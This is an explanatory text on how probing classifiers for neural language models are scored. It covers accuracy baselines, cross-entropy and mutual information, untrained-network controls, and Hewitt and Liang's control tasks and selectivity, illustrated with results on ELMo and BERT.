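# Scores for Probing Classifiers: Control Tasks, Control Functions and Why Accuracy Is Not Enough

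## Probes, representations and the quantities used to score them

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The property might be the part of speech of a word or the kind of object in a photograph. The larger network's weights (the numbers it acquired in its own training) stay fixed while the probe is trained. When a probe does well on new examples, researchers have often concluded that the network encodes the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, points out that a high score may instead reflect the capacity of the probe.

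Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, tentatively dates the first such studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for simple classifiers that they attached to the layers of image-recognition networks. A layer is one stage of the computation, which takes in the vectors from the stage below and puts out new ones. They compared the probes to thermometers that take readings in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes' error fell from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the last layer probed.

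The debate over how to score probes developed in research on language, and its first experiments used two networks from 2018, ELMo and BERT. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which combines two language models. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other predicts it from the words after it. Both have two layers and were trained on about 30 million sentences. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides, with 15% of the text selected for prediction. One version has 12 layers of 768-number vectors, and the other has 24 layers of 1,024-number vectors.

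Both are small by present standards, but the same procedure is used on their successors. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) work on vectors from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, language models with seven to eight billion weights. Part-of-speech tagging, the standard task of the early work, is also still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to languages that the early experiments left out.

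### Words, tags and vectors

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence with its grammatical class. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace much of the vocabulary for these classes to a Greek grammar of about 100 BC, which listed eight parts of speech, including noun, verb, pronoun and adverb. Modern lists make finer distinctions. For example, the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical labels, has 45 tags, with separate ones for singular and plural nouns.

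*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "love" to show why part-of-speech tagging needs context. The word is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", but its spelling is the same in both.

The example depends on the distinction between word types and word tokens. A type is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of that word in a text. Smith (2019), in *Contextual Word Representations*, illustrates this with the sentence "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text." It has thirteen tokens, counting the full stop, but eleven types, because "word" and lower-case "a" each occur twice. "Love" is a single type, and the two sentences about blindness and music contain two tokens of it. Most English types take only one tag, but those that take several are so common that they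 make up between 55% and 67% of all tokens in two standard corpora.

A network handles words as vectors, or lists of numbers. The simplest is the one-hot vector, which has one position for every type in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Later methods produced shorter vectors in which similar words get similar numbers, but each type still had only one vector, so "love" had the same vector as a noun and as a verb. ELMo and BERT compute a vector for each token from the whole sentence around it. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. Peters and colleagues showed the difference with the word "play". Among the older type-level vectors, its nearest neighbours were a mixture of nouns and verbs, mostly related to sport. With ELMo, the vector for "play" in a sentence about baseball was closest to the one for "play" in another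 sentence about a ballplayer, and the vector for "play" in a sentence about Broadway was closest to the one for "play" in a sentence about actors.

### One experiment from start to finish

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran a typical experiment on ELMo. They froze the network's weights, passed the sentences of the Penn Treebank through the network, and kept the first-layer vector for each token. They then paired each vector with the treebank's tag for that token.

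Hewitt and Liang trained the probe on the pairs from 39,832 sentences. For each token, the probe received only the vector, not the word or its neighbours, and output a probability for each of the 45 tags. Training adjusted the probe's own weights to raise the probability of the correct tag. Hewitt and Liang then measured accuracy on held-out sentences from the treebank, as the share of tokens for which the most probable tag was correct. A simple probe reached 97.2% and a more elaborate one 97.3%.

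The held-out sentences matter because a flexible classifier can memorize its training examples and score well on them without learning a rule that generalizes. For comparison, Peters and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each ELMo layer and scored 97.3% on the first and 96.8% on the second, while systems built specifically for tagging scored between 97.3% and 97.8%.

In Belinkov's general description of probing, an original model $f$ computes a representation $f_l(x)$ of the input $x$ at layer $l$, and a probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. A probing dataset pairs inputs with their correct values of $z$. The score depends on the model, the probe, the probing dataset and the data that $f$ learned from. In the essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt accordingly qualifies the testable hypothesis, which is that the representation has features that predict the property,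 that a particular family of functions can pick up after training in a particular way on a particular dataset, that hold for examples outside the training set, and that do better than some baseline representation.

### Linear probes and MLP probes

The "family of functions" is the design of the probe, and two designs dominate. A linear probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the representation of one token, $A$ is a table of weights with one row per tag, and $b$ is a list with one further number per tag. Multiplying $h$ by a row of $A$ and adding the matching entry of $b$ gives a score for that tag. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. If there were only two tags, with scores of 1.39 for noun and 0 for verb, the probabilities would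 come out at 0.8 and 0.2.

A linear probe can only score each tag by a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so the boundary between any two tags is flat. A practical advantage, which Alain and Bengio mention, is that fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more further steps in between. With one such step, or hidden layer, the formula (leaving out the added constants) is

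$$\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)).$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $g$ is a fixed function (not the probe, in this formula) that replaces every negative number with zero. This allows curved and broken boundaries, so the probe can respond to combinations of features that no weighted sum could capture. A second hidden layer repeats the step.

The two designs differ greatly in size. ELMo's first-layer vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights. Hewitt and Liang's default MLP had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and therefore more than a million weights. This MLP scored 97.3%, 0.1 percentage points above the linear probe.

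### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

Accuracy measures only whether the top-ranked tag is correct. Several of the proposed scores instead use the probabilities behind the ranking. These scores draw on four quantities from information theory, and a toy example is enough to define all four.

Suppose "love" is a noun in half of a collection of sentences and a verb in the other half. Let $T$ be its tag, and let its representation, $R$, take only two values, $a$ and $b$, equally often. The word is a noun with probability 0.9 when $R = a$ and a verb with probability 0.9 when $R = b$.

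**Entropy** measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome of probability $p$ carries a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter. Entropy is the average surprise,

$$H(T) = \sum_t p(t)\log_2\frac{1}{p(t)}.$$

With noun and verb equally likely, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. Knowing the representation reduces the uncertainty. What remains on average is the conditional entropy, $H(T\mid R)$, and since the odds are 0.9 to 0.1 whichever value turns up, it comes to

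$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

**Mutual information** is the size of the reduction:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) \approx 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

It depends only on the true probabilities, not on how much computation is needed to get from the representation to the tag.

A probe does not have access to the true probabilities and has to supply its own, which the formulas below write as $q$. Suppose that it has learned the right tendency but is too cautious, and gives the likelier tag a probability of 0.8 where the truth is 0.9. **Cross-entropy** is the average surprise under the probe's probabilities, when the outcomes occur with their true frequencies:

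$$H_q(T\mid R) = 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} \approx 0.522 \text{ bits}.$$

Lower cross-entropy is better. Training usually minimises cross-entropy too, so a probe's score in bits is its training objective measured on held-out data.

**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is the average of $\log_2(p/q)$ under the true distribution $p$:

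$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.053 \text{ bits}.$$

The conditional entropy, 0.469, and the divergence, 0.053, add up to the cross-entropy, 0.522. This is no accident of the numbers. For any tag $t$ and representation $r$,

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q(t\mid r)} = \log_2\frac{1}{p(t\mid r)} + \log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)},$$

because the two $p$ terms cancel. Averaging each term over the true distribution turns the left side into the cross-entropy, the first term on the right into the conditional entropy, and the last into the KL divergence, averaged over representations:

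$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid r)\big)\big].$$

A probe's cross-entropy is the sum of the true conditional entropy of the labels given the representation and a KL divergence that measures the probe's error. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities match the true ones. Cross-entropy therefore cannot fall below the true conditional entropy, so subtracting it from the label entropy $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the labels and the representation. Pimentel and colleagues base their account of probing on this bound.

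Here is the toy case with three probes, all of which rank the tags in the same order:

| Probability given to the likelier tag | Accuracy | Conditional entropy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | $H(T)$ minus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.053 | 0.522 | 0.478 |
| 0.90 (the truth) | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.208 | 0.677 | 0.323 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. The one case in ten that the overconfident probe in the last row gets wrong adds heavily to its cross-entropy. Taking that cross-entropy at face value would lead to an estimate of 0.323 bits of information in the representation instead of 0.531.

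Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text. Researchers can compute the average of $\log_2(1/q)$ for the correct tags of the held-out tokens, which approaches the cross-entropy as the number of tokens grows, but they cannot split the result into its two parts.

Pimentel and colleagues measured these quantities for a multilingual version of BERT, with MLP probes. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. Their English data has 16 tags with an entropy of 3.61 bits, compared with 4 bits if all the tags were equally common. The probe's cross-entropy on the test set was 0.23 bits, about the same as if it always gave the correct tag a probability of 85%. The representations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, subject to sampling error, or about 94% of the tag entropy. In Marathi, the cross-entropy was much higher,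 at 0.76 bits, with a tag entropy of 3.17 bits. But the Marathi probe had 2,997 training tokens, while the English one had 203,762. The higher cross-entropy could come from poorer representations, too little training data, or Marathi tags that are harder to determine even from the whole sentence.

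## Why a probe's accuracy does not show what the representation contains

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer predicts tags with 97.2% accuracy. That accuracy depends on both what the representation supplied and what the probe learned from the correct tags in its training data, and it does not separate the two. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Because of this problem, Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of them instead as craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on their materials.

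### The argument in principle

According to Hewitt and Liang, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing of the input. To see why, let $x$ be a sentence with one word marked, let $h$ be the representation, and let $\tau$ be the rule that gives the marked word's correct tag. If $h$ loses nothing, some function $d$ recovers the sentence from it, so $d(h) = x$. It follows that

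$$\tau(d(h)) = \tau(x).$$

The left side is a function of $h$ alone, and it gives the correct tag every time. If the probe's family of functions includes this one, or a close approximation, training on enough examples can find it.

The argument does not depend on how the network produced $h$. It would also apply to a vector that listed the letters of the sentence as numbers, although few people would say that such a vector represents grammar. The argument also works for any property that the sentence determines, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A lossless representation has exactly as much mutual information with the tag as the sentence does.

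Low accuracy does not show that the property is missing from the representation, either. The probe may have been too weak to compute $\tau(d(h))$, or may have had too few examples to learn it from. Belinkov quotes early papers that took low accuracy as a sign that the property was missing.

Real probes have limited size and data, so the argument does not prove that any particular published accuracy is misleading. To find out how much the argument matters in practice, researchers needed representations that could not have learned any grammar, such as those from networks with random weights.

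### Untrained networks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared four tasks for training LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time: predicting the next word, translating English into German, producing the neighbouring sentences, and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). They took all the training text from the same collection, in amounts from one million to 63 million sentences. As a baseline, they included untrained LSTMs with random weights.

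Zhang and Bowman then trained the same kind of probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, to predict Penn Treebank tags from each network's vectors. They trained probes on all the tagged training sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1% (about 400 sentences). For comparison, they gave each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data. The table shows the accuracies, with the untrained network's first layer in the second column.

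| Tagged sentences used | Untrained network | Best language model | Most frequent tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

When the probe had all the labelled data, training the network on millions of sentences raised the probe's accuracy by only about three percentage points. With 1% of the labelled data, it raised accuracy by twenty points, and the probe on the untrained network did worse than the word-by-word guess. Zhang and Bowman saw the same pattern on a harder task with 1,327 labels, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours. The gap between the trained and untrained networks on that task was about 8 points with all the labelled data and about 22 with 1% of it.

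Even the ranking of the networks depended on how much data the probe was trained on. With all the tagged sentences, the untrained network beat every autoencoder, the best of which scored 93.1%. With 1% of them, about 400 sentences, every autoencoder's first layer beat the untrained network's. A researcher might therefore conclude that learning to reproduce sentences removes grammatical information or adds it, depending on the amount of probe data.

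Zhang and Bowman argue that an untrained LSTM still mixes the neighbouring words into each vector, so a probe with enough tagged text can pick out those words and memorize which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to use a single word's vector to identify another word some distance away, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes did better with the untrained networks than with any of the trained ones. This shows only that the probe could have memorized word combinations. The collapse on 400 sentences, which contain far fewer combinations, is further evidence that it did.

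Accuracy can also mislead in comparisons between layers. In most of the trained networks, tagging accuracy was higher from the first layer than from the second. The untrained networks showed the same difference, with 93.7% against 90.5% in one case, so the difference alone does not show that training put parts of speech in the lower layer. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the network's design may cause it.

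Later experiments confirmed how strong this baseline is. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's context-independent word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on the untrained LSTM's output and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. An MLP probe scored 97.1% and 97.0%, respectively. On accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer would seem to have learned nothing about parts of speech from context.

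How much of a probe's accuracy remains when the network's weights are randomized depends on the task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe scored 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the random version and 97.8% on the trained first layer. Random mixing of neighbouring words accounted for 4.4 of the 6.5 points that context added. In labelling phrases by type, the three scores were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so random mixing accounted for only 1.7 of 10.5 points. Accuracy is least informative on tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, that a probe can mostly solve by knowing which words are nearby.

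### A dictionary in place of a network

A lookup table can score well on part-of-speech tagging without a neural network. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) built one in *Pareto Probing*. It gives each word its most common tag in the training set, and any word not in that set the most common tag overall. The table ignores context, so "love" has the same tag in every sentence. It was correct for 86% of English words, 87% of Finnish, 86% of Basque, 83% of Turkish and 72% of Marathi. A similar table for the grammatical relation between two words reached 68% accuracy in English.

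An accuracy above 90% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because most of it can be achieved by knowing the word and how it was tagged before. If the word can be identified from the representation, the probe can learn a table of words and their tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly warns that a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech.

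*Pareto Probing* attributes much of the problem to the tasks and proposes probing for the full grammatical structure of a sentence, which no word list can supply. In four of the five languages, BERT did clearly better on that task than vectors that ignore context. Harder tasks help but do not solve the problem, because the argument in principle covers every task. Researchers may also have good reason to ask about a simple property.

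### Rankings that change with the random seed

When probes score close to 100%, the differences in accuracy between representations become very small, and other influences can outweigh them. Voita and Titov trained the same probe on ELMo's two layers with different random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices in training such as the probe's starting weights. With one seed, accuracy was higher on the first layer (97.48% against 97.31%). With another, it was higher on the second (97.48% against 97.38%).

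ELMo was the same in both runs, so only the probe can explain the reversal. On the test set of 56,684 words, the first layer's lead was about 96 words and the second layer's was about 57. Averaging over many seeds would give a more reliable ranking, but it would not show whether a tenth of a percentage point matters, or whether the difference comes from the grammatical information in the layer or from how easily a probe can recognize words in it.

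The design of the probe can make a larger difference. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. From the same ELMo layer, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. Neither score is a more correct measure of the representation than the other. Voita and Titov found that, for ELMo's bottom layer, most of the probe designs they tried scored higher on tags assigned to words at random than on the real tags.

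### Baselines and what they leave open

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Some researchers compare the score with a ceiling, such as the performance of humans or of a system built for the task. More often, researchers compare it with one of three baselines.

The simplest baseline is the **majority class**, the score for always giving the most common label, which corrects for lopsided data. In one experiment on BERT, a probe scored 93.5% on named entities (people, places and so on) and 89.5% on detailed part-of-speech tags. The most common label covers 86.1% of the entity data but only 13.2% of the tagging data, so the probe beat the baseline by 7.4 points on entities and 76.3 points on tags. But the majority class does not correct for how well the words alone predict the labels, which the lookup table shows can be most of the score.

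**Static word embeddings**, which have a single vector for each word type, come closer to doing so. If a contextual representation beats them, the difference should reflect what it gained from the rest of the sentence. But static vectors are themselves trained, so they may already contain the property. They can also score higher than the contextual representation. In *Pareto Probing*, static fastText vectors gave higher tagging accuracy than BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every level of complexity tested for a linear probe. So did one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity. If the difference in accuracy measured BERT's information about grammar, that amount would be negative in these languages.

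A probe can be about as accurate on random static word vectors as on trained ones. When Zhang and Bowman used the full treebank, both kinds gave accuracies of about 90%, with no significant difference between them. With 1% of the data, the best trained vectors reached 89.7% and the best random ones 79.5%.

The third baseline is an **untrained network** with the same design as the trained one. The difference between their scores is meant to show the effect of training, but it may also reflect differences in what the probe learns. Untrained LSTMs preserve the neighbouring words better than trained ones, so a probe on an untrained network can rely more on memorizing them. The strength of the baseline also depends on how much of the network is randomized. Zhang and Bowman randomized everything, including the word vectors, while Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which makes the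 baseline much stronger.

Interest in random networks as a baseline for probes has revived. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper describes a similar result in which a simple probe, applied to a BERT with random weights, predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. It argues that findings about a trained network should have to pass a statistical test against randomized versions of that network. For probing, this test removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects considerably smaller. The paper also lists milder alternatives, such as randomizing one block of the network or using a partly trained copy, but each of these comparisons tests something different.

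Other recent work builds baselines from the text alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a baseline based on weighted word counts in a test of moral distinctions, and requires the probe to beat it by at least ten percentage points. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probes 16 language models with up to 14 billion weights for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. It tests the probe on words not used in training, so that the probe cannot memorize the answers. Its baseline is the best of several predictors that use only simple features of the word, such as its length and the set of letters it contains.

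Acharya and colleagues' conclusions depended on the baseline. They probed the vector at the end of a sentence that mentioned a word without asking about its spelling. Compared with the majority class, this vector seemed to retain part of the information about the word's last letter that was present when the prompt did ask, but essentially none was left when they used the word-only baseline instead. The vectors for the word itself beat the word-only baseline in all 16 models, but about 70% of that advantage was already present in the input embeddings, before the first layer.

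### Present, easy to read out, or used

Belinkov notes that researchers have taken a probe's high accuracy as evidence of a representation's "quality", or of the "readability" or "usability" of its information, often without defining these words. Interpreting accuracy in these ways involves at least three questions.

There are three separate questions to ask about a property and a representation. The first is whether the property is **present**, meaning that the representation reduces uncertainty about it at all. Mutual information measures this, and any property that the input determines is present in a lossless representation. The second is whether the property is **easy to read out**, meaning that a small probe, or one trained on few examples, can find it. Zhang and Bowman's results with 1% of the data are evidence about this. The third is whether the network **uses** the property to produce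 its own output. A probe trained separately on stored vectors cannot show this, however it is scored, because the calculation does not involve the network's output.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's final vectors. They trained a linear probe for the property, found the directions the probe relied on, and deleted them by projecting the vectors onto the remaining directions. They repeated this with new probes until none beat guessing the majority class by more than one point. They then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

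Before any deletion, BERT's word predictions were about 94% accurate. The accuracy was this high because the input included the word to be predicted. The table gives the results for three of the six properties.

| Property | Majority class | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 31.76% | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
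| Named entities | 86.09% | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.25% | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could predict whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, far above the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Yet removing this information from BERT's representations improved its predictions by 0.21 points. Removing part-of-speech information made them 32 points worse. Across the six properties tested, there was no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property harmed BERT's predictions, although six is a small number for such a test.

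The experiment removes only what a linear probe can find, and only at the last step before the prediction, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase starts had a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while the random control lowered it to 57.46%. The experiment still shows that a property can be easy to decode from a layer even when the prediction made from that layer hardly depends on it.

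In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present with 82.79% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A probe on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data reached 82.93%.

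Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a related experiment on the full training data, Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, and the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. A researcher who credited the original score to the sentence-judging task would have been wrong about both where the information came from and what it was for.

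Probe accuracy can differ from a vector's effect on the network's output in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. Probes read the count accurately from some vectors in the last layer, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

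### What a score has to provide

A score of zero should mean that the representation contributed nothing to the result, but no fixed accuracy value means this. In part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a probe on ELMo reaches 97.2% accuracy. That is about seven points higher than assigning each word its most frequent tag, but only 0.9 points higher than a probe on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network. Anyone who proposes a score therefore has to say which contributions it subtracts and justify that choice.

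A percentage point of accuracy does not always mean the same thing. In Zhang and Bowman's full-data results, the untrained network scored 3.9 points higher than the most-frequent-tag baseline, which removed 39% of the errors. The best language model added another 3.2 points, but this removed 52% of the remaining errors. Bits have a fixed definition in terms of probability, which is one reason several later proposals use them.

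When probes are used to compare representations, the ranking should not depend on the random seed, the width of the probe's hidden layer or the number of tagged sentences. If it does depend on one of these, the reported result should include that setting, as in "layer 1 is better for linear probes trained on 400 sentences".

The requirements for measuring how much information a representation contains conflict with those for measuring how easily it can be extracted. To estimate the amount, a researcher should use the strongest probe available, since a weak one will miss some of the information. To measure ease of extraction, the researcher has to limit the probe or penalize its complexity, because otherwise a property that takes a million weights to extract will score the same as one that takes a thousand. Finding out whether the network uses the property requires experiments in which the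 researcher changes the representation and observes the output.

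## Control tasks and the selectivity score

Untrained networks and lookup tables give baselines for a probe's accuracy, but neither measures how much the probe can memorize by itself. To measure this directly, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe a second time, on the same vectors but with made-up labels that follow no rule of grammar. They called this second task a control task and defined the probe's selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies.

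In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt uses an invented language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, to explain the problem. An imaginary network represents each word by one of two symbols and does not distinguish R from S, so a probe that receives only the symbols cannot tell R from S either. Real representations, though, are long vectors that probably also identify the word. A probe can then memorize which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy rises, and a researcher might credit the network with a distinction that the probe learned from the labelled data.

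### Building a control task

A control task has the same inputs and the same set of labels as the real task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type in the vocabulary. They then relabelled the corpus, giving every token the label of its type. If $C(v)$ is the label drawn for type $v$, the control labels for a sentence $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are

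$$C(x_1), C(x_2), \ldots, C(x_T).$$

Hewitt and Liang drew each control label from the distribution of real tags over the treebank's tokens, so that common tags, such as singular noun, would also tend to be common among the control labels. They say the exact distribution is not crucial. Each label's share in the two tasks matches only approximately, because a very frequent word such as "the" increases the share of whatever label it receives.

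Suppose that the whole training corpus consists of "love is blind" and "they love music". It has six tokens but five types, since "love" occurs twice. Two of the six tokens are nouns, two are verbs, one is an adjective and one is a pronoun. Each type therefore has a one-in-three chance of drawing "noun", the same chance of drawing "verb", and a one-in-six chance of drawing each of the other two. This is one possible result:

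| Token | Sentence | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | love is blind | noun | pronoun |
| is | love is blind | verb | noun |
| blind | love is blind | adjective | verb |
| they | they love music | pronoun | verb |
| love | they love music | verb | pronoun |
| music | they love music | noun | noun |

"Music" has its real tag in the control task by chance. "Love" has two real tags, but the control task labels it a pronoun both times, so context is irrelevant and the probe only has to recognize the word. Grammar does not help either, since nothing about English explains why "blind" and "they" share a label.

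ELMo cannot have learned these labels in training, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards. Its vectors can only help the probe tell words apart. The probe's accuracy on the control task therefore depends on how easily it can recognize the word from the vector and how many arbitrary word-label pairs it can store.

### Why the labels belong to word types

A simpler design, the shuffled-label control, would permute the labels among individual tokens. In the toy corpus, "love" might then be labeled an adjective in one sentence and a noun in the other. A large probe could still memorize all six training tokens, but this would not help it label a new sentence such as "music is love", because its labels would be unrelated to the earlier ones. The best strategy would be to guess one of the two most common labels, which would be right a third of the time. A tiny probe could do equally well,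 so accuracy on held-out text would not measure how much either probe can memorize.

Because each word type has one label, a probe can learn the answers for the new sentence. In the example above, the answers are noun, noun and pronoun, and a probe that has memorized the labels of the five words gets all three right. Held-out accuracy now measures how well the probe has memorized labels for words. Hewitt and Liang contrast this design, which has a strong but non-linguistic structure, with earlier experiments in which researchers gave every training example its own random label to test whether large networks could fit pure noise.

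The difference matters in recent work that uses "selectivity" for both designs. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports selectivity for four networks that forecast time series, using random labels that are not tied to types. Accuracy on this control stayed near chance everywhere. In one network, accuracy on a group of real tasks rose by 26.71 percentage points through the first layer and selectivity rose by 26.70, so subtracting the control barely changed the measured rise. The paper acknowledges that this control does not measure the probe's capacity, and limits capacity by using only linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a control task simply as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", which fits both designs.

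Because the labels belong to types, even a perfect memorizer has an upper limit. It can know the label of a word that occurred in the training data, but it has to guess the label of any other word. If $c$ is the share of evaluation tokens whose type occurred in training, and $a$ is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the ceiling is

$$c + (1 - c)\,a.$$

In the new sentence "silence is music", the types "is" and "music" appeared in the probe's training data, but "silence" did not. The probe has at best a one-in-three chance of labeling "silence" correctly, so the ceiling on its expected accuracy is $2/3 + 1/3 \times 1/3$, or about 78%.

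The ceiling on control task accuracy is high for the Penn Treebank because most words in a new sentence have occurred before. When Voita and Titov repeated the control experiment, a probe on ELMo's context-independent word vectors scored 96.3% on the test set, so the ceiling is very unlikely to be lower than that.

If the training and evaluation data have no types in common, the ceiling drops to chance and the control stops working. This happened in part of *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which probed two Pythia language models, with 410 million and one billion weights, for 12 properties. Five of the properties were statistics on how often words or short sequences of words occur. For these, the researchers kept the types in the training and test sets separate and scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for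 perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The control probes could not predict the values for unseen types, and their $R^2$ was negative. Subtracting these negative scores made the selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

### A control for grammatical dependencies

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task to accompany the task of predicting each word's head, the word it grammatically depends on. In "they love music", the head of both "they" and "music" is "love", which is the root of the sentence and has no head. The probe chooses the head's position from all the positions in the sentence. They left the root out of the scoring and marked each choice separately, without requiring the choices to form a tree.

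A random position for each word type would not work as a control label, because sentences differ in length. A type that had drawn "position seven" would have no valid answer in a sentence of three words. Instead, each type draws one of three rules with equal probability:

- attach to itself;
- attach to the first word of the sentence;
- attach to the last word of the sentence.

If "they" is randomly assigned the rule "last", "love" the rule "itself" and "music" the rule "first", the control answers for "they love music" are "music", "love" and "they". To predict them, the probe has to identify each word, apply the rule it memorized for that word, and find the position the rule specifies.

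The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. For a word with vector $h_i$, it gives each position $j$ the score $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $A$ is a matrix of weights, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the positions. With ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors, even this probe has about a million weights. The MLP probes concatenate $h_j$ and $h_i$ and compute one score from the combined vector.

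### Selectivity on ELMo's first layer

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, for the same kind of probe and the same representation:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

These are the results of Hewitt and Liang for ELMo's first layer. The MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and none of the probes had any special limits on its complexity. (Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

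| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Head of each word | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

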